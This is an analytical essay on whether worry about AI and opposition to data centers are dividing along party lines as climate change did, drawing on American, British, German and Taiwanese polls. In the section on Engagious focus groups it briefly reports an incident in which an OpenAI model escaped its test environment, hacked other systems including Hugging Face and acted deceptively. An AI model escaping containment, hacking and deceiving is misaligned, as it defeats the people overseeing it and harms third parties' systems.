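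The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed about 3,200 adults and compared the words used by opponents of data centers in each party. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common in both parties. "Environment" was also common in both, but much more so among Democrats.

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison by ideology, but its polling was for Climate Power, a campaign group that wants data centers to run on clean energy. In one experiment, 3,034 people saw random pairs of complaints about data centers and picked the more concerning one in each pair. Respondents picked higher utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included them, more often than any other complaint. The figure was 67% among conservatives and 62% among liberals.

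Conservatives were also more likely to choose the loss of public land or farmland (63% vs. 56%) and approval without meaningful input from residents (61% vs. 54%). Air pollution from fossil fuels was the only one of the 11 complaints in the published results that liberals chose more often (53% vs. 49%).

The published list of complaints seems incomplete, though. If people always pick one complaint from each pair, the average complaint wins half of its matchups, but all 11 published complaints won more than half. Some complaints that people chose less often must be missing. Most of the 11 won less often among liberals than among conservatives, so liberals must have chosen the missing ones more often. Water use is not among the 11. The published results therefore show that conservatives care about bills, land and local control, but they don't show everything liberals care about.

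Blue Rose also asked 5,428 people whether they would support a data center near their community if it ran mainly on particular energy sources. With wind or solar power, 56% of liberals and 50% of conservatives were in favor, compared with 20% and 42% with coal or natural gas. The 36-point difference among liberals suggests that much of their opposition is about emissions. If they were mainly afraid of AI, the power source should have mattered less. A campaign group has reasons to want this result, and "clean energy" is an appealing phrase, so the true effect is probably smaller.

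### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided local measures on data centers. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of those, with a median of about 77% of the vote. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved.

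Margins like these are hard to reach without votes from both parties. In a town with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican voters, a restriction needs at least 54% of the Republicans to win 77% of the vote, even if every Democrat supports it. That minimum is lower in a heavily Democratic town and higher in a Republican one. But no precinct or county analysis of the measures by party seems to have appeared, so it isn't known how many of the 47 places lean Republican. These places are also unusual, because 21 of them are in Ohio and measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry about a project.

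Lundry reports that CBS News's national exit poll found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. The AP Voter Poll found majorities opposed in both red and blue states. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but that Republican opponents still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

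### A cause of the left, or a conservative reason to oppose AI?

These results may mean that data centers are turning AI into an environmental cause of the left. Democrats account for most of the growth in concern about AI's environmental impact, and liberal Democrats are the most negative group in Pew's data. Voters may also have begun to connect the issue with the Democratic Party. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Hart Research conducted that poll for Climate Power, so it also has a sponsor with a stake in the result. Eleven months earlier, 23% of Navigator's respondents trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more.

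Data centers also give conservatives reasons to oppose AI that don't depend on caring about the climate, such as bills, lost farmland and decisions made without them. *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections*, a column in the conservative outlet TheBlaze, makes this case to Republican politicians. Heatmap reports that nearby residents and environmental advocates have sued to stop a project in reliably Republican Stokes County, North Carolina. Republicans also seem willing to put local concerns ahead of the AI race. In an August poll reported by Issues & Insights (2026), 53% of Republicans thought limiting the local impact of data centers should come before maintaining American leadership in AI, and 36% thought the reverse. Among Democrats the split was 67% to 21%.

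I think the first interpretation is right about worry over the environment, and the second is right about data centers but not yet about AI. Opposition to local data centers rose among Trump voters between January and July, but conservatives were no more worried about AI ending humanity in September 2026 than in 2023. A person can oppose a local data center and still want the country to build AI, just as many people accept nuclear power but don't want to live near a plant. In Gallup's March survey, 43% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats opposed a nuclear plant in their area, a gap about as wide as on data centers.

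The data on Democrats are consistent with a stronger link to AI. Their opposition to data centers grew during the same months that liberals seem to have become more worried about AI causing human extinction. Data centers could have made liberals more hostile to AI in general, or growing hostility to AI could have made them oppose data centers. Something else, such as dislike of the technology companies or of President Trump's support for the industry, could also have caused both. Polls that survey different people each time can't show which explanation is right.

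### Opposition to data centers and fear of catastrophe

No published survey seems to link opposition to data centers with concern about AI catastrophe. The nearest evidence is about general attitudes to AI. In Navigator's December poll, people with a favorable view of AI supported a local data center by 52% to 21%. They were 49% of the sample and total support was 36%, so about 21% of everyone else must have supported one. That gives a phi coefficient of 0.33 between liking AI and supporting a data center. This is a stronger link than the one Gallup found for environmental worry, although the polls differ in timing and method.

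Few opponents give AI as their reason. Lundry reports that in an October survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai, 15% gave "AI harms" as their main worry about data centers, while 23% gave higher electricity bills. OpenAI paid for the survey, and "AI harms" could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. In Gallup's open-ended question, concerns about AI made up most of the opposition that was not about resource use, pollution, quality of life or economic costs. Quinnipiac's three reasons did not include AI.

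If environmental worry were the only thing connecting opposition to data centers with concern about AI catastrophe, the link would be weak. Opposition to data centers correlates with environmental worry at about 0.25. If environmental worry correlated with catastrophe concern at 0.35, in the middle of the range suggested by studies of other unrelated dangers, the expected correlation between opposition and catastrophe concern would be 0.25 × 0.35, or about 0.09. In March, Quinnipiac asked the same people how concerned they were about AI and whether they would oppose a data center, but it published the two sets of answers separately, so the published results don't show how they were related.

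## Why did climate change divide the parties, and are the same causes acting on AI?

In 1990, Democrats and Republicans in the United States worried about climate change to about the same degree, and the gap between them took roughly two decades to open. Researchers have attributed the gap to signals from party leaders, dislike of the proposed remedies, clashing cultural values and industry campaigns. Any of these could also divide the parties on AI, but there is little evidence that they already do. Several of the AI polls fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that people distrust a technology more when the other party governs.

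### How the climate gap opened

Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans worried almost equally about global warming and about five other environmental problems, including air pollution and toxic waste. Guber added the six answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated the gap between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex. The estimated gap was 1.0 points in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

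The parties' beliefs about warming itself diverged later. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) tracks yearly answers from 2001 to 2010 to a Gallup question on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The table adds Guber's figures for 1998.

| Effects of global warming have already begun | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
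|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 | −0.01 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 | 0.11 |
| 2003 | 60% | 42% | 18 | 0.18 |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 | 0.25 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 | 0.35 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | 0.41 |

For the first ten years, the gap widened mostly because Democrats' views shifted by 30 points, while Republicans' shifted by 5. Then the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell by 13 points in two years. Most of the drop came between the 2008 and 2009 polls, when Barack Obama became president.

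The gap on AI extinction looks more like the first of these periods, because it also opened on the left. In September 2026 the ideology gap was 17 points, about as wide as the climate gap in 2001, when 67% of liberals and 49% of conservatives thought warming had begun. By 2010 the figures were 74% and 30%. The comparison is loose, because the climate question was about a fact and the AI question was about a feeling. But it makes it less reassuring that conservatives are still worried about AI. In 2008 many Republicans still accepted that warming had begun, and a good number of them had changed their minds a year later.

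Agreement about a danger isn't much reassurance either when people disagree about policy. Guber cites a 1998 study by Stephen Klineberg and colleagues in which liberals and conservatives reported similar levels of worry about environmental problems but differed on questions that involved government. That pattern appeared before the gap in worry about the environment. Local officials showed a similar pattern on AI in 2023, as did the public in the Annenberg surveys of 2026.

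### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that shows supporters what people like them think about an issue. Most voters can't evaluate climate models, so they adopt the views of politicians and commentators they trust. They may also reject a view because politicians they dislike hold it. Guber relies on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that public opinion stays fairly unideological while leaders agree and divides once leaders disagree along party lines.

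Republicans seem to have been reacting against Democrats as well as following their own leaders. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls to measure climate skepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986. They used automated analysis of news coverage to track its possible causes. Skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk gave further evidence that the cues influenced skepticism.

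The experiment matters because the time series alone can't separate Republicans' reactions to what Democratic leaders said about climate change from their reactions to the laws those leaders were often proposing at the same time. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to whether they doubted evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, both subjects should have shown the same pattern.

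Liberals and conservatives who say they know more about climate change are further apart on it. Over the decade that McCright and Dunlap studied, 83% of liberals who said they understood global warming very well thought it had begun, compared with 64% of other liberals. Among conservatives the figures were 36% and 46%. Guber takes this to mean that people pick up party cues as they learn about an issue. But people with firm views are also likely to claim to understand the subject, which could produce the same result. An earlier study of the 1997 debate over the Kyoto climate treaty found that cues had the strongest effect on people who knew little.

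Republican leaders have sent a fairly clear cue on AI. The Washington Times (2026) connects the parties' diverging views of AI companies with an administration that favors deregulation, more infrastructure and national competitiveness, and that has reversed earlier federal oversight. If voters mainly imitated their own leaders, conservatives should have become less worried about extinction from AI, but they haven't. Liberals have become more worried, as we would expect if voters mainly reacted against the other side's leaders. That would be Merkley and Stecula's result with the parties swapped. The only evidence for it is that the timing coincides, though, and many other things happened in AI between 2023 and 2026.

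A better test would attach a party leader's name to a position on AI and measure the effect, but no published experiment seems to have done this. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, removed the speakers' names from the statements they showed to voters, and their experiment with candidates named no national leader.

In the experiment, everyone would read the same warning about AI extinction, randomly attributed to President Trump, a leading Democrat or nobody in particular. Detecting a 10-point change in the share of Republicans who are concerned would take about 390 Republicans in each of the three groups. Seeing whether Democrats react the same way would take as many Democrats. Pollsters could also look for the pattern that McCright and Dunlap found. If cues from party leaders are shaping opinion, the gap between the parties on AI should be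 widest among people who say they know a lot about it.

### Solution aversion

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that this partly explains Republican skepticism about environmental science. In their account, conservatives doubt climate change because they object to the taxes and regulations that seem to follow from accepting it, not because they fear a warmer world less.

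In the main experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address it. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise by at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example on new green technology. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

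The effect is large, but each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. Even if the climate experiment had 188, half of them Republicans, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 19 points. Liberals reacted similarly on the subject of crime. When the proposed answer to violent home break-ins was looser gun control, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. So the mechanism isn't limited to conservatives, and it could affect either party's view of AI.

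The obvious remedy for AI risk is also government regulation, so solution aversion predicts that Republicans will doubt the risk. For the most part they haven't. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Cobb County Courier) describes a poll in which 58% of respondents favored strict government regulation of AI. The researchers had expected a partisan divide on the question, because the parties differ on regulating business, but they found none. In the same poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought that AI would threaten the future of humanity (phi = 0.07).

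Regulating AI may not yet feel like a cost to most voters. A carbon tax makes driving to work more expensive, while someone else pays for safety tests on a new AI model. The clearest sign of aversion comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation and, because they mistrusted bureaucracy, preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in the abstract. But participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, whereas solution aversion would link their support to that worry.

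That could change if the remedy became more painful. A slowdown that let China take the lead might be such a remedy, since Trump voters in Politico's September poll particularly wanted to keep that lead. To test for solution aversion directly, researchers could give everyone the same forecast of an AI catastrophe and vary only the remedy, for example by proposing a new federal agency to some people and lawsuits or better engineering to others. If Republicans found the forecast less believable when it was paired with the agency, solution aversion would already be affecting their views on AI.

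### Cultural values

Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds that people accept or dismiss evidence about a risk according to what accepting it would imply about their group. It places values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to a stronger sense of community. Individualists who respect existing hierarchies admire commerce and industry, so they resist evidence that industry is dangerous. People with egalitarian and communitarian values are already suspicious of industry, so they believe such evidence more easily.

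Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, tested the theory on about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Each person first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technical measures to offset warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The third, a control, was about traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, based on real research, reporting that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought.

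People with opposing values disagreed less about whether the climate study was sound after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations higher, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. In the American sample, the emissions story also widened the divide compared with the control.

Geoengineering neither widened nor narrowed the divide compared with the control group. The divide over the risk of climate change itself did not differ significantly between the three groups. Kahan and colleagues argue that nobody outside a laboratory is in a control group, because people always hear about climate science together with some proposal. Like Campbell and Kay, they varied the remedy and measured belief, so neither experiment can show whether people were rejecting the policy itself or what it seemed to imply about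 people like them.

For AI, the best evidence is from before the release of ChatGPT. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults that used Kahan's two scales along with measures of risk aversion and skepticism about technology. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once and lets values affect support for AI both directly and through the benefits people expect. The model explained 27% of the variation in how much people expected to benefit from AI, compared with 13% for a version in which values had no effect. For support for government regulation, the figures were 20% and 8%.

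So values mattered, but they did not divide Americans over AI as they do over climate, because both individualists and egalitarians expected more benefit from AI than other people did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that egalitarians are usually warier of new technology and suggest that the public may see automated systems as fairer than the people they replace.

This may have depended on what people understood AI to be at the time. The survey described AI as a technology that diagnoses skin cancer, blocks spam and predicts what people will buy. An egalitarian in 2026 is at least as likely to think of billionaires and data centers. If egalitarians have since turned against AI and individualists haven't, the two groups would now be divided over it much as they were over climate change, but there seems to be no later survey with the same scales. The 2021 study also covered AI's benefits,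 use and regulation, but not catastrophe.

### Industry campaigns

McCright and Dunlap trace the divide over climate to an organized campaign. In the early 1990s, after environmentalists had persuaded policymakers to take global warming seriously, conservative foundations and think tanks worked with the fossil fuel industry to discredit the science. They promoted a few dissenting scientists. *Social Bases of Climate Change* (2009) notes that most of these scientists benefited substantially from ties to fossil fuel associations and conservative think tanks. American reporters, used to giving both sides of a story, quoted the dissenters far more than their standing in science justified. When Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders took up the same arguments.

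The campaign happened, but its effect on voters is in dispute. In Breakthrough Journal's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula see "relatively little evidence" that it meaningfully reached or influenced the public directly. They point instead to the cues Republicans received from Democratic and liberal leaders. The two accounts overlap, since a think tank that persuades politicians can change what voters hear from them. But they lead to different predictions about AI, because a campaign that works only through politicians should have little effect on voters while Republican politicians disagree with one another.

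Oil companies had reason to deny that their product was dangerous, but the heads of several AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Some investors disagree with them. Soon after Trump's executive order on AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Congress nine principles for federal legislation. Toscano and Stone showed voters a statement by its co-founder Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation and "far from a risk that we should fear." Without knowing who had made it, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

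Optimism seems a weak message in general. Engagious also tested a script against regulation, and participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But the climate campaign tried to make the science look unsettled, which is easier than making people enthusiastic about coal. A similar campaign on AI would have more expert disagreement to point to, because the risk of extinction from AI is far less settled among experts than human-caused warming is.

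### Does worry follow the presidency?

People's worry about AI may also depend more on who is in power than on what AI does. In Pew Research Center polls, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats under President Biden in 2023, but the parties were equally concerned five months into Trump's second term. The party with more confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also changed over roughly the same period.

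Older polls also fit a pattern in which the partisan gap over AI reverses when the White House changes parties. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite surveys from 2017 and 2018, during Trump's first term, in which liberals were more likely than others to expect AI to deepen inequality and reduce employment. In their own survey, a few months into Biden's term, liberals tended to see AI as a benefit to themselves and to society, including through its effects on work. By 2026, Democrats were again the more worried party. The surveys asked different questions, though, and someone can expect AI to increase inequality and still think it useful overall.

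The presidency explains worry about extinction less well. If worry followed the presidency, conservatives should have been clearly more worried than liberals in 2023, but they were ahead by only 3 points. Their worry should have fallen once Trump took office, but it did not. In spring 2026, more than a year into his term, the party gap was still only 4 points. Any effect of the presidency on extinction worry would therefore have to be slow and limited to the left.

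A simple calculation shows what the explanation would imply. Suppose that the gap consists of a fixed part, a, and a part, b, that adds to the gap under a Republican president and subtracts from it under a Democrat. For the ideology gap on extinction,

a + b = 17 and a − b = −3,

so a = 7 and b = 10. For the party gap in confidence in the government, which was −16 points in 2024 and 13 in 2026, a = −1.5 and b = 14.5. On this reading, opinion of the government's competence depends almost entirely on who is president, while extinction worry also has a lasting lean to the left. Two unknowns will always fit two numbers, however, so only a reading under the next Democratic president could show whether the model is right.

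Climate change never followed this pattern. The gap on whether warming had begun grew under George W. Bush and kept growing under Obama. *Backlash or reinforcement?* finds that around Trump's first inauguration in 2017, Democrats and independents appeared to become more convinced about climate change, while Republicans' beliefs barely moved. Under all three presidents, the party that had lost the White House moved most, which widened the gap.

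Voters' reactions against presidents could have divided the parties on climate change because the presidents took predictable sides. Republican presidents played climate change down and Democratic presidents stressed it, so voters who reacted against the president moved further toward their own party's position whoever was in office. Whether the same happens with AI depends on what a Democratic president would do. One who promoted AI as eagerly as Trump has would give Republicans a reason to become more worried than Democrats. One who warned about extinction and regulated heavily could lead Republicans to doubt the risks, as Democratic leaders seem to have done on climate.

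The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What should be visible now | Gap under a Democratic president |
|---|---|---|
| Party cues | The gap is widest among people who know most about AI politics | Widens if the president warns about AI, shrinks or reverses if the president promotes it |
| Solution aversion | Republicans doubt the danger more when the remedy is regulation | Widens once costly rules are close to passing |
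| Cultural values | Egalitarians are more worried than individualists | Changes little |
| Industry campaigns | Conservatives who hear the campaign are less worried | Widens if companies fight new rules |
| Governing party | Worry is higher on the side out of power | Shrinks or reverses |

A Democrat could become president in January 2029 at the earliest. If the party gaps on all the AI questions reversed soon afterward, whatever the new president said about AI, that would favor the governing-party explanation over the others. If the gap in trust in the government reversed but the gap in worry about extinction did not, the presidency would explain the first gap and something else would explain the second. The existing polls roughly suggest this mixed explanation, which is probably the best guess for now.

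### What could keep AI from following climate

Republican politicians are divided over AI, as they no longer are over climate. Trump and the party's congressional leaders have tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who led a House task force on AI, reportedly discussed a federal framework with the White House. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked the technology as "against the working man, his liberty and his worth." In Toscano and Stone's survey, 44% of voters agreed with Hawley's statement, more than with any pro-AI statement. Only Pope Leo XIV's call for AI's builders to show moral discernment drew more agreement, at 60%.

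Since voters didn't know whose words they were reading, this measures the argument's appeal rather than Hawley's. It shows that a Republican who attacks AI has a receptive audience. The argument also gives Republican voters a way to worry about AI without agreeing with Democrats. McCright and Dunlap report that climate skepticism had become a litmus test for Republican candidates by 2010. If candidates in Republican primaries started having to prove that they didn't fear AI, that would be an early warning that AI was following the same path. But Hawley's complaint is about workers and a rich elite, so it may sustain worry about jobs and power better than worry about extinction.

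In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems for dangers that include loss of human control. By Zaller's argument, such joint warnings should keep public opinion less partisan, as long as neither party becomes identified with them. On climate, Guber suspects that Al Gore's campaigning both drew attention to the problem and emboldened opponents.

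The Engagious tests suggest that the source of a warning matters for AI too. The firm ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. One narrative worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to an emerging problem and then to catastrophe, and ended with specific rules, such as federal testing and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

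The July version relied on warnings from heads of AI companies, which had left conservatives unconvinced. In August, Engagious replaced them with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering. An incident may persuade people of both parties more easily than a spokesman because it doesn't come from anyone they already distrust.

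These were focus groups, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the sponsor. The August script also differed from the July one in acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction, and in claiming that AI is dehumanizing instead of that it makes people dumber. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the incident. Participants also heard no rebuttal from a politician they trusted, the kind of opposition climate scientists faced.

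National opinion has not yet shifted as opinion in the focus groups did. In September, 44% of conservatives were concerned about extinction, and that share should have been higher if news of the incident had persuaded many of them. Perhaps most had still not heard of it, or had heard of it, as usual, from sources that had already decided what it meant.

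## Is the pattern the same outside the United States?

People on the left also worry more about climate change than people on the right in other countries, including Britain and Germany, but the foreign evidence doesn't show that worry about AI consistently follows the same divide. Germans on the left wanted slightly more safeguards on AI than Germans on the right, while more liberal Taiwanese saw less risk in AI than more conservative ones. In Britain, voters who worry about AI seem to be leaving the governing Labour Party for both the Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. Most of this evidence is about everyday uses of AI or about policy, and little of it is about extinction.

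### Britain

Britons are wary of AI. In King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, a survey of 2,000 people in April 2026, 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it would be positive for humanity. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the largest AI companies. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a series of public warnings about AI.

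YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports a poll from around the time of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, when the news was full of warnings about human extinction. When Britons heard about AI, 50% thought first of its effect on everyday life, such as jobs, and 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival. These answers are a poor measure of worry, though, because someone can think of jobs first and still fear extinction.

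In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to draw up contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, according to YouGov, up 20 points from 2022 and 37 points from 2016. For climate change, 82% wanted plans. At least 46% must have wanted both (82 + 64 − 100), but about 52% would have if the two answers were unrelated, so the totals don't show whether people who wanted one were more likely to want the other.

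The few British results on views of extinction by party, from YouGov in 2022 and Elsey and Moss in 2024, suggest that people on the right were more inclined to name technology or AI as a cause, but in both surveys respondents had to choose among threats.

On September 10, 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Because the question is about likelihood, any gap between Green and Reform voters would be more comparable to the 17-point American party gap on whether climate change is likely to cause extinction than to the American series on concern about AI.

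British voters do divide along the usual party lines over taxing AI. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?* reports that 47% supported a tax on work done by AI instead of people and 20% opposed it. Support was 55% to 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among Reform voters. The gap between voters for the parties of the left and Reform voters was 21 to 24 points (phi 0.21 to 0.24), about as wide as the American partisan gap on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI.

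The tax question, like the questions about corporate taxes that American local officials answered in 2022 and 2023, probably measures attitudes to taxes as well as to AI. Even so, 58% of Conservatives and 52% of Reform voters with an opinion supported the tax.

The National Centre for Social Research's *British Social Attitudes 42* (2025) concludes that digital skills and income may influence attitudes to AI regulation more than political orientation does.

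### Voters leaving Labour

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* contains the British finding that fits the climate pattern least. YouGov collected the data from 2,911 adults in December 2025, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. People who had stopped supporting Labour were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. Former Labour supporters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and those who didn't tended to move to Reform.

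The Greens and Reform are at opposite ends of British politics on climate change. If people who worry about climate change also tended to worry about AI, worry about AI should have been much more common among people moving to the Greens than among those moving to Reform. Diffusion's account suggests instead that people with similar worries about AI chose different parties because they disagreed about whether government could do anything about it.

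These results don't show that AI drove these voters away, and Diffusion acknowledges that it "isn't the whole story." People who abandon a governing party are often unhappy about many things, including prices and health care, and may report more worry about almost anything. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether they became worried about AI before or after they gave up on Labour. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who are equally discontented in general but differ in how much they worry about AI.

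Britain's government was on the left in 2026, so the country is useful for testing the idea that people worry more about AI when the other side governs. That idea predicts more worry among Conservative and Reform voters than among Labour voters, while the opposite should hold if AI worry follows the same party divide as worry about climate change. The Greens are less informative because they were out of power and on the side most concerned about climate change, so both explanations predict that their voters would worry.

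### The existential question in Britain and the United States

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked the same question about existential risk in both countries in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, a study mainly of how people react when a campaigner or a chatbot contacts them about politics. They recruited 1,800 people in each country through Prolific in February and March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and party. Before the experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements about AI's risks.

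| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | 5.40 | 5.48 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread job losses | 5.07 | 5.10 |
| Military AI can escalate conflicts unintentionally | 5.00 | 5.21 |
| People risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions | 4.82 | 4.83 |

The existential statement drew the most agreement in both countries, and the 0.08-point difference between the countries is within the margin of error of about 0.10. But "could pose" is a weak claim, as in Quinnipiac's question, and the word "unchecked" makes the statement even easier to agree with. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The averages therefore don't show that Britons and Americans fear extinction more than job losses.

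Britons who worried about one danger from AI tended to worry about the others, much as Americans did. The four answers formed a consistent scale, with an alpha of 0.81 in the United Kingdom and 0.82 in the United States, which implies an average correlation of a little over 0.5 between any two answers. The scale covered only AI, so it doesn't show whether these Britons also worried about climate change.

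Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recorded each person's party and left-right position, but they used views of AI risk to explain reactions to the chatbot and did not analyze what explains those views. Their data are public, so other researchers could check how worry about existential threats varies by party. The British sample included about 242 Green and 282 Reform supporters, enough to detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a point between them. Comparing Labour supporters with Conservative and Reform supporters together would detect a difference of about 0.16 points.

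The data might also allow a rough test of the link between views on AI risk and concern about climate change. After rating AI's risks, participants named one political or social issue that mattered to them. If the public files include those answers, researchers could compare the risk ratings of people who named climate change with everyone else's. Since the AI questions came first, naming climate change could not have affected the ratings. The comparison group would still include people who care about climate change but care more about something else.

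### Germany

Germany has a party that voters closely identify with the environment, so its supporters are a good group to compare with everyone else. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans in March 2024. Participants rated how important four features were to them in choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. One was safety, defined as having measures to prevent "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content."

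The researchers ran a separate regression for each country to separate the effects of party, left-right position, support for free speech, use of AI, gender, education and age. The table's party columns give the difference between supporters of the Greens or the Democrats and other people who were alike on the other traits. The remaining columns give the change for each step to the right on a seven-point political scale. An asterisk marks results too small to distinguish from zero.

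| Feature | Greens, Germany | Democrats, United States | One step right, Germany | One step right, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 0.30 | 0.04* | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Safety measures | 0.31 | 0.16* | −0.10 | −0.04* |
| Less bias | 0.40 | 0.05* | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.02* |

In Germany, Green supporters and people further to the left cared more about safety, as they would if views on AI divided along the same political lines as views on climate. But the differences were small. A Green supporter at 2 on the political scale would rate safety about 0.7 points (0.31 + 4 × 0.10) higher than a supporter of another party at 6, near the opposite end. That is about 0.4 standard deviations.

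Together, the traits in the model, including politics, explained only 5.3% of the variation in Germans' answers on safety. The correlation between any one trait and the answers can't exceed the square root of that share, so the correlation with politics was at most 0.23. In Kahan's American survey, the correlation between politics and the perceived risk of global warming was almost three times that.

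The American estimates of how politics relates to AI safety ratings are weaker than the German ones, but they point the same way. The difference between the countries is not statistically significant for either party (p = 0.35) or left-right position (p = 0.19), so the asterisks on each country's estimates don't establish that politics matters more in Germany. Gender mattered more than party in the United States, where women rated safety 0.69 points higher than men did.

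The table also gives a reason to doubt that Green supporters were reacting to danger. They gave higher ratings than other Germans by about the same amount on accuracy, safety and the promotion of social values. They may have higher standards for technology in general, or use the upper end of the scale more often. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think party cues played a part, since the German Greens have campaigned for strong rules against misinformation and hate speech online. Such a cue would come from the party's digital policy, not its views on climate change.

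The Greens were also part of Germany's governing coalition at the time. If having their party in power made people less worried about AI, Green supporters should have cared less about safeguards, but they cared more. That counts somewhat against the governing-party explanation, though people can want safeguards on a chatbot without being worried about AI.

### Taiwan and earlier European evidence

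The relationship was reversed in Taiwan before the release of ChatGPT. Wen and Chen, in *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, surveyed 502 people in February 2020. They measured political ideology by people's views on eight issues from Taiwanese referendums and debates, including same-sex marriage, the death penalty, a fourth nuclear power plant and changing the country's name to Taiwan. Their measure of perceived risk was close to a measure of concern about AI catastrophe, because two of its three statements were that AI will threaten human society and that it will challenge society's continuity.

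More liberal people saw less risk from AI, after controls for party preference, knowledge of AI, science news and other traits. They did not see more benefit, and party preference was not linked to how much of either people saw. Wen and Chen call ideology a weak predictor overall. Following science news and knowing more about AI predicted people's views of its benefits better than ideology did.

The average risk rating was 2.86 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, so most respondents were not very worried. They came from a university's participant database, and 79% had a degree, so the result may not hold for Taiwan as a whole. The political scale also included independence from China and military service, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as left and right in Europe.

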